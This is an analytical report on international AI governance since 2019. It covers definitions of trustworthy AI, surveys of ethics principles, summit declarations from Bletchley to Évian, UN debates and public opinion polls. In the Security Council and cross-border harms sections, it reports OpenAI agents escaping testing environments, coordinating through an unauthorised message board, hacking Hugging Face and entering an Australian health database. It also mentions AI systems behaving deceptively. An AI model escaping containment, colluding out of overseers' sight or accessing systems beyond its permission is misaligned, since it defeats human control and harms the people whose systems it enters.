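# Global governance of AI, big tech and trustworthiness: how far the consensus goes

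## What trustworthy AI, big tech and a real commitment mean

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of principles, promises, standards, treaties and laws through which governments, international organisations and companies try to steer how AI is built and used across borders. It began to take its present form in 2019, when a European Commission expert group and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, each published an account of "trustworthy AI". Many more texts followed, and nearly all favour AI that is safe, fair and under human control. Some leaders also worry about the companies that develop it. At the United Nations in September 2024, as the law and policy journal Just Security reported, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva criticised an "unprecedented concentration" of power in AI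 companies based mainly in the Global North.

Two governments can endorse trustworthy AI but mean different things by it, and they can sign a text that doesn't require either of them to do anything.

### Three definitions of trustworthy AI

The definition of AI is fairly uncontroversial. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, uses almost the same words.

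"Trustworthy" is harder to define. The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's expert group, set out three conditions, that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and spell them out in seven requirements. The OECD text has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI, plus five recommendations to governments. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency for measurement and standards, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It is a guide for organisations that want to manage the risks of their own systems.

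| Theme | European Commission expert group | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Within the human rights principle | No separate item; shutdown and human intervention come under "safe" |
| Technical soundness | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Within the human rights principle | Privacy-enhanced |
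| Openness | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Within the human rights principle | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate item |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

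The three texts overlap heavily. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) treats them, along with a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, as consolidating a single notion of trustworthy AI, and a developer who met one list in good faith would already meet most of the requirements in the others. All three are voluntary, and the expert group's 2020 follow-up is a self-assessment checklist.

NIST and the European experts differ on what to do when two aims conflict. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter on the subject in NIST's framework, treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree and says organisations must strike a balance for each use. Making a system easier to interpret can reduce privacy or accuracy, and where data are sparse, privacy techniques can lower accuracy enough to affect fairness. Only "valid and reliable" is a necessary condition, which underlies the rest, and NIST leaves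 the exact thresholds to human judgment. The European experts were stricter, since their guidelines exempt some rights, including human dignity, from any balancing, as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) note in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form.

Politics also affects what these lists include. In 2024 the OECD revised its principles, partly to address misinformation and to add an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its own framework. As an OECD member, the United States therefore supports an international text that covers subjects it has told its own agency to drop.

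The American vocabulary has also changed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "super intelligence (SI)" where the agency once wrote "AI", and a US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), has adopted the term in guidance for its examiners. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for comment, the successor to the 2023 text.

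None of the lists in the table includes the developer's market power as a test of trustworthiness, so a system could satisfy all of them even if one company controlled the chips, the cloud and the model. The OECD comes closest, advising governments to adapt their rules to "encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

### The dispute over the word

Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust well placed, and people can trust something that lacks it or distrust something that has it. Laux and colleagues object that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated trustworthiness as a different idea, the judgment that a system's risks are acceptable. The law would ban systems with unacceptable risks. "High-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, could go on sale after an assessment found the remaining risks acceptable. Developers, who want to sell their systems,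 would make most of these assessments themselves.

Laux and colleagues argue that institutions earn trust over time, through controls, communication and accountability, and that a yes-or-no verdict before a product reaches the market cannot supply it. They also doubt that outside auditors would be impartial, because auditors would depend on fees from developers, who could apparently choose their auditor. An auditor hoping for repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. A developer big enough to dominate the demand for audits would make this problem worse, so the dispute over what trust means is also about market power.

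There is little evidence on what makes people trust AI. A review by Laux and colleagues, which covered only the public sector, included nine empirical papers, none with participants from the EU. In one, a Japanese experiment, more people trusted an AI-assisted care plan when told that a human was still in the decision loop. Laux and colleagues infer that this assurance might raise trust even where the human has little or no effect on the outcome. Their warning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

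Ho and Caals (2024) argue in reply, in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, that acceptable risk is a means the Act uses, while trustworthiness belongs to the whole arrangement of supervisors, expert panels, certification and fines around it. A patient cannot inspect the software that reads a scan. But a high-risk system carries the CE mark, the EU's label of conformity, which the patient can rely on because authorities oversee the process behind it. Ho and Caals call such stand-ins "proxies of trustworthiness".

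The reply seems right about what the law is trying to do. It does less to address the worry about who judges, since a mark is only as reliable as the check behind it. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework has yet specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, or how anyone could verify that a system meets the threshold. EU lawmakers also disagreed about the test. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the Commission's version would require developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the European Parliament's introduced a standard of what is "reasonably" acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) treats the choice of method as political, and adds that companies have an incentive to get their systems into a lower risk class, where fewer duties apply.

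Some philosophers go further and hold that trusting a machine is a category error, because a machine has no intentions or goodwill. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reply that trust in AI and trust between people share a core but differ. For governance, it is enough to call AI trustworthy if it meets stated requirements, such as safety, security, fairness, transparency and human oversight. Under this definition, it always makes sense to ask who set the requirements and who checked that the AI meets them.

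### Big tech and the AI laboratories

In the AI debate, "big tech" means the few very large technology companies that control much of the chips, cloud computing, models or distribution that AI depends on. The term has no legal definition. The American companies usually named are Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and most people now add Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent hold comparable positions in China.

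The specialist laboratories, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, grew up around a single product, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They compete with big tech and depend on it. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, while Google also sells rival models from its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. The distinction between specialist laboratories and big tech matters because different laws cover different companies. A safety law that applies to whoever trains the most powerful models will cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Competition law, which deals with cartels, mergers and the abuse of market power, also covers companies that supply chips or cloud services, whether or not they train frontier models.

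### From declaration to enforced law

Public statements about AI come in forms that look alike in a headline and differ a great deal in force. The weakest is the declaration, a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. The UN's Pact for the Future of 2024, with its annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, is non-binding in this way. An OECD recommendation is a little firmer. The OECD classes it as not legally binding, but expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. (An OECD "decision", by contrast, binds every member that does not abstain.)

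A voluntary commitment is a public promise, by a company or a government, that no authority can enforce. It may be more specific than a declaration, and a company that breaks it risks embarrassment. Technical standards set out procedures or measurements precisely enough for an auditor to check. Most are optional until a law or a contract refers to them, which is one reason governments compete to shape them. NIST encourages international standards bodies to build its voluntary framework into their own texts.

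A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Its full duties begin when it has ratified the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and enough other states have done the same for the treaty to enter into force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which Just Security describes as the first legally binding global treaty on the subject, needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Even in force, it binds states and reaches companies through national law. Those laws change conduct when an authority has the power, staff and will to investigate and punish violations, and without these a statute is closer to a declaration.

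A text can skip stages. The OECD's definition of an AI system went almost directly from a recommendation into the AI Act, without a treaty in between. The expert group's seven requirements did not get as far. Ho and Caals find them in the Act's recitals, the opening explanations that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

Different bodies work at different stages. The United Nations has the widest membership and mostly convenes discussions. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies, academics and civil society, held its first session in July 2026, according to the timetable in the OECD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). A separate UN scientific panel assesses the evidence. The OECD writes principles and definitions and tracks national policies. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counted 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, behind the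 principles by the 2024 update. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain the same year, bring governments and companies together and usually end in declarations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafts treaties. National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart at NIST, now called CAISSI, test models and develop testing methods. A recent example is the draft guidance behind NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a system gives its users.

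### Five questions to ask of any promise

The legal form of a text is only a rough guide to how strongly it binds anyone. It is more useful to ask who is bound, what they must do and by when, who checks, and what happens if they don't comply. To use two invented examples, "developers should test their models" is a much weaker commitment than "developers above a set size must report a serious incident to a named agency within 15 days or pay a fine".

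| Question | "Should test" | "Must report" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Nobody in law; "developers" could mean anyone | Developers above the size threshold |
| To do what? | Test, by any method and for any risk | Report serious incidents |
| By when? | No date | Within 15 days |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The named agency |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | A fine |

Almost any company could endorse the first sentence, and a company that ran one trivial test could claim to have honoured it. A regulator could enforce the second sentence, but it is much narrower. It requires no testing and leaves out every developer below the threshold, however dangerous its model.

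A rule that supplies all five answers may still not work. Someone has to define "serious incident". NIST's May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants, covered both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A law that counted only injuries would miss the theft of a model. The rule must also specify whether the 15 days start with the incident or on the day the developer learns of it. An agency that hears of incidents only from the companies concerned cannot easily tell whether a developer that reports nothing has had no incidents or has failed to report them, so it needs some power to inspect. And if the fine is small relative to a company's revenue, the company may choose to pay it rather than comply.

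The OECD recommendation names the governments that adhere to it and says what they should promote. It sets them no deadline, and they face no penalty for ignoring the principles, but an OECD committee must report on implementation within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that.

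## What governments, companies and the public have agreed since 2019

People who write principles for AI mostly choose the same few words. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, international organisations, charities, professional associations and a few other groups. The researchers sorted the contents under 11 principles and counted how many documents mentioned each.

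| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal or private information |
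| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | Well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The five most common each appeared in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues took as a sign of convergence, at least in vocabulary. But a document counted towards a principle if it used any of the related terms. A company's promise to test its software for bias and a campaign group's demand for a legal right to challenge automated decisions would both count towards "justice and fairness", although only the legal right would give citizens something they could use against the company.

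Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom or what it applied to and how to put it into practice. On transparency, the most popular principle, some documents called for developers to disclose their source code, and others called for disclosure of how developers used data, what their systems could not do, or who had invested in them. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, which let an outsider inspect the system, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions, which usually leave the developer in charge of what outsiders see.

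The principles can also conflict. Developers who want to reduce bias may need larger and more varied data sets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data. The documents rarely specified which principle should take priority, or who should enforce any of them.

### A larger count, with the same problem

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their contents under 17 principles. The most common principles were much the same as in 2019, except that a combined category of reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness joined the top five, appearing in 78% of documents. Governments mentioned transparency most often (89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%).

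Documents in the larger collection also sometimes define the same principle differently. The Chinese company Tencent proposed in its ethical framework to explain the decisions of AI systems "when appropriate". The accounting firm PwC wanted people to be able to examine the model and its training data, and to see the reasoning behind each decision. Both count as support for transparency, but under Tencent's wording the developer can choose when to explain. On fairness, the Internet Society wrote of opportunities for all, while a New Zealand industry forum asked only that AI systems not unjustly harm people. Most documents held developers accountable for their systems, but some extended that responsibility to users and even to algorithms.

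Approaches to privacy also varied. Corrêa and colleagues cite an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues, who compared a Chinese white paper on AI standards with an Indian discussion paper, both from 2018. According to the Chinese paper, AI could be used to collect more information from people than they had consented to give. The Indian paper called for a public awareness campaign so that people could give meaningful consent.

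Few of the documents proposed making any of this compulsory. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of them as soft law, meaning guidelines without legal obligation, and found that 4.5% proposed binding rules. (A document could do both.) Even among documents from governments, which alone can make law, the share was only 18.7%. The figures of 4.5% and 18.7% imply that nine documents proposed binding rules, all of them from governments. Practical tools for applying the principles appeared in 2% of the documents.

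The documents hardly mentioned market power. Corrêa and colleagues' category "cooperation/fair competition/open source" appears in 45.8% of the British documents, but a document could be counted for praising open software or data sharing without mentioning monopoly. They call the measures proposed against mass unemployment and monopolies "infantile at best". The 2019 review lists minimising concentrations of power as one strategy under beneficence, citing a single document.

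These counts mostly describe an earlier period, since nearly two-thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019. The team could read only five languages, all European, which helps explain why it found 11 Chinese documents and 58 American ones. About 2% of the documents dealt only with long-term dangers, such as AI that escapes human control, while just over half covered both long-term and present-day concerns. Governments took up the long-term dangers together in November 2023.

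### From Bletchley to Évian

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier AI. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. They acknowledged the potential for serious, "even catastrophic", harm from the most capable models, and affirmed that the companies developing those models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Governments had rarely put this in writing before, and the United States and China had never done so together. The signatories made modest commitments to identify risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them, develop policies in their own countries and meet again. They also "encouraged" developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

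The UN General Assembly then adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It covers only non-military AI, and its most far-reaching paragraph calls on states to refrain from using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

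The American and Chinese resolutions in the UN General Assembly reflected less agreement than they suggest. The American resolution attached a definition of trustworthy AI to a development agenda that poorer countries already supported. The Chinese resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which Beijing could use against American restrictions on chip exports and Washington could read as a general endorsement of open markets. Because such resolutions are recommendations, neither government had to settle which reading was correct.

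In September 2024 the Assembly's members adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of the Pact for the Future. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment, which delegates dealt with in a quick round of voting before adopting the package, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future Highlights* (2024). In the Compact's AI chapter, governments committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Both now exist, though commitments like these are easier for governments to keep than a promise to restrain an industry.

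The summit series moved to Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as joint goals, and 16 companies made safety pledges. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more specific statement than the leaders' declaration. They agreed to work on thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples included models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join the ministers' statement.

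The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, with much more on access, jobs and energy than on catastrophic risk. It is one of the few texts in the summit series to touch on market power. Its signatories listed "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities but did not say which markets were too concentrated or what a competition authority should do about them.

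The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

Both governments joined the consensus again a year later, when the United States, Britain, China and the EU all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). News reports differ on the number of signatories because some count organisations as countries. *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (Business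 Today, 2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*). The headline calls all 91 nations, but the total is 89 countries and the two organisations.

The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called *chakras*. They include human capital, social empowerment, science, economic growth, secure and trusted systems and wider access to AI resources. The language is mild even for a summit text. In the preamble published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the participants "believe" that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits, and say that the choices before them call for "further international cooperation". CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts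 declaration* describes the principles as voluntary. The declaration therefore did not require the United States to accept international regulation, which it still did not support. This probably explains why it signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris.

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France in June 2026, where executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the French company Mistral AI joined them for a working lunch. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders adopted nine declarations. In one, they called for a safer digital space for children, with chatbots that adapt their language to the user's age and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and its most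 detailed text on frontier AI, even though officials had updated the code's reporting framework in May.

The table below compares these texts on the five questions. None of them is legally binding, so the second column lists the governments that agreed to each text. A dash means the text contains no answer. The Évian entry covers only the child-safety declaration, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it.

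| Text | Who agreed | To do what | By when | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify shared frontier risks and develop national policies | — | — | — |
| US-led Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Promote trustworthy AI; refrain from systems that cannot comply with human rights law | — | — | — |
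| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Proposals before the Paris summit | — | — |
| China-led Assembly resolution, July 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Help developing countries to build AI capacity | — | — | — |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members | Create a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Talks to begin in the 2024–25 session | General Assembly, in a 2027 review | — |
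| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Widen access, avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable | — | — | — |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | Cooperate voluntarily under seven pillars | — | — | — |
| Évian child-safety declaration, June 2026 | G7 leaders | Make digital services, including chatbots, safer for children | — | — | — |

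The last column is empty for every text. Only the Compact has an entry under "who checks", and it is the governments themselves, who will review their progress together. Two texts have dates, but these are for preparing or negotiating something, not for changing how anyone builds AI. Governments missed the Seoul deadline and faced no consequences.

The content of the texts also changed as more governments joined. The relatively few signatories at Bletchley and Seoul wrote about weapons, oversight and thresholds, while the two or three times as many at Paris and New Delhi wrote mostly about access and development. Wider membership may have caused this change, but so may the hosts, who set the agendas, and the change of American administration between Seoul and Paris. Still, no summit text has yet been both as widely signed as New Delhi's and as specific as the Seoul ministers' statement.

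### The General Assembly and the Security Council in September 2026

Governments now talk about AI far more than they did in 2022. At the end of the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, announced that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke had raised AI. Four years earlier, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, only five had. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) records that more delegations mentioned AI in 2026 than mentioned climate change or human rights.

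Rahman's count of mentions, however, doesn't separate delegations that wanted a treaty from those that wanted data centres. Many leaders framed AI as a question of governance, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), but they meant different things by that. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from outside the main AI powers. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which everyone would benefit from AI in areas such as healthcare, housing and social security. Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier development but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

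These positions are compatible as long as they remain general. A convention that limited who may train the most powerful models might please Türkiye, but if the countries already leading in AI wrote the limits, it could be the gatekeeping that Pakistan fears.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened it as a ministerial briefing. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the background. In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI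 agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

France also made the legal argument that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security, because it gives more people access to expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This argument would matter a good deal if other members accepted it, because the Council can impose obligations on states, which the General Assembly generally cannot do. But the United States and China each hold a veto, and the Center on International Cooperation reports that they answered France from opposite positions, with the American representative warning against any drift "toward global governance". The briefing put frontier AI on the Council's agenda but created no obligations.

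### What the public wants

Surveys show broad public support for regulating AI, including through international rules. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, is the largest recent survey. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI regulation was necessary, and only 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Asked what form regulation should take, 76% favoured international laws, 71% regulation by government and industry together, and 69% regulation by national governments.

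International law came out slightly ahead of national law, which is striking because almost all binding rules in this field are national or regional. But the answer was easy to give. Respondents did not have to weigh international rules against something they might value, such as cheaper services or earlier access to new models, and "international laws" could mean anything from a ban on certain weapons to a common label for chatbots.

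For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 and asked whether they trusted particular governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the EU. Only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, the two countries that dominate frontier AI.

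Pew also asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The public is worried but not hostile, and these answers don't clearly show how strict people want governments to be. Together, the surveys suggest that many people want international rules but would not trust the US or China to write them. Both polls were taken before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so they may understate current concern.

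Governments' priorities differ somewhat from those of other groups. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This split resembles the change in the summit texts after Seoul, though the people who send submissions to the UN are not a representative sample of the public.

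### The countries that were absent

Few countries wrote the early rules, which counting signatures can hide. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. They included the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Of the UN's 193 members, 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of the seven. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had taken part in all of them.

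Those seven countries are the members of the G7. No other country could have had a full score, because the sample included a G7 statement, and several of the other initiatives were open only to members or invited guests. These restrictions explain less well why 118 countries, more than 60% of UN members, took part in none of the seven initiatives, since taking part in just one would have kept a country out of that group.

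The same gap appears in the studies of principles. Jobin and colleagues found no document from an African or South American country, apart from those of international bodies. Corrêa and colleagues, who reviewed more than twice as many documents, found one from Africa and seven from Latin America. They suspect that their method missed some of the debate, and note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members already had data protection and privacy laws. Even so, the most widely cited lists of what makes AI trustworthy drew on very little writing from the places where most of the world's people live.

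Participation has widened since 2024. The New Delhi declaration has been endorsed by 89 countries, though about a hundred UN members have yet to join. The Global Dialogue in Geneva was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society, but its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

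## The case for binding international rules and a body to enforce them

The declarations of 2023 to mid-2026 left the main decisions about frontier AI to the companies that build it. Some heads of government, researchers, lawyers and campaigners want common rules that states enforce. Most of them accept some version of the same argument. The harms from the most capable models cross borders. A company that slows down to make its models safer loses ground to its rivals, so its promises to be careful become harder to keep as competition increases. Governments put similar pressure on one another. States should therefore agree on limits that apply to everyone and check that they are followed.

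### Harms that cross borders

Supporters' main evidence is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, entered outside computer systems without permission. The best known are the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the intrusion into an Australian government health database. The Australian case illustrates the argument most clearly, because Australia can investigate afterwards or restrict OpenAI's products at home, but it has no say in how an American company trains, tests or supervises its agents.

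The incidents also changed what official bodies were willing to say. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology.

Misuse can cross borders too. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe how researchers used AI to search for poisonous molecules and found 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make and deliver the poison to use it as a weapon. But a person who obtained such a system in one country could use it against people in another, whose government had no chance to regulate it.

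None of this by itself shows that the world needs an international authority. OpenAI is an American company, and a strict American law could in principle have covered the two best-known incidents. So supporters also have to explain why companies and governments won't do enough on their own.

### Why promises might not hold

In September 2026, after a research leader at Anthropic had publicly warned about the speed of AI development, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies with arms manufacturers. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The international lawyers Koh and Walton likewise argue that the industry's own warnings demand urgent legal work between states (*How International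 Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, 2026).

An invented example shows one possible reason why executives who fear their products continue to build them. Two companies each have a new model, and each can release it now or wait six months for more safety tests. The numbers are one company's gains, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 1 |
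| Company releases now | 4 | 2 |

The company gains one unit more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and gain 2, although both would have gained 3 by waiting. A promise to wait doesn't change these payoffs unless a company that breaks it loses customers or staff. A fine of more than 1 for early release would make waiting the better choice. The fine has to be larger if inspectors miss some violations. If they catch only half, it must be more than 2, because a company will take into account its chance of escaping the fine.

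The result depends on the payoffs. If executives believe that rushing could end in a disaster that ruins them as well, releasing first might be worth only 2.5 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to wait as long as its rival did, and would mainly need reliable information about what the rival was doing. Inspectors might be enough to provide that, without large fines. Only evidence from real companies can show how often they break safety promises.

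The companies could also agree to wait, though competition law may treat such an agreement as a cartel. Governments can impose the delay by law, but if one government acts alone, companies abroad may take the lead. Supporters argue for common limits for this reason, and some executives accept part of the argument. Aguirre reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council in September for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. A regulator with power to halt their work would go well beyond those requests.

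### From red lines to the Call for Control

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" for AI, meaning uses or behaviours that states would forbid whatever their benefits. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) lists ten Nobel prize winners among the signatories, as well as former heads of state and founders and senior staff of major developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the signatories warned that some advanced systems had already behaved in deceptive and harmful ways while developers were giving them more freedom to act.

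The signatories wanted the red lines to build on companies' existing voluntary commitments and make them enforceable. But the appeal contains no specific red line, partly because its organisers were unsure how to word one. This made it easier to sign but left governments with the hardest part, deciding what the red lines should be. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, they had not agreed on any.

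Heads of government issued their own appeal on 21 September 2026, on the initiative of Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. News reports differ on how many countries joined. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carries 22 names. These represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 20 countries, while Aguirre wrote of 22. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries and the Commission. A late signature could explain the difference, since the Call remained open to other leaders.

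The 20 extended beyond rich democracies to include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, alongside Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, India and Japan were not on the launch list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out that France was also absent.

The leaders made three requests:

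1. They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

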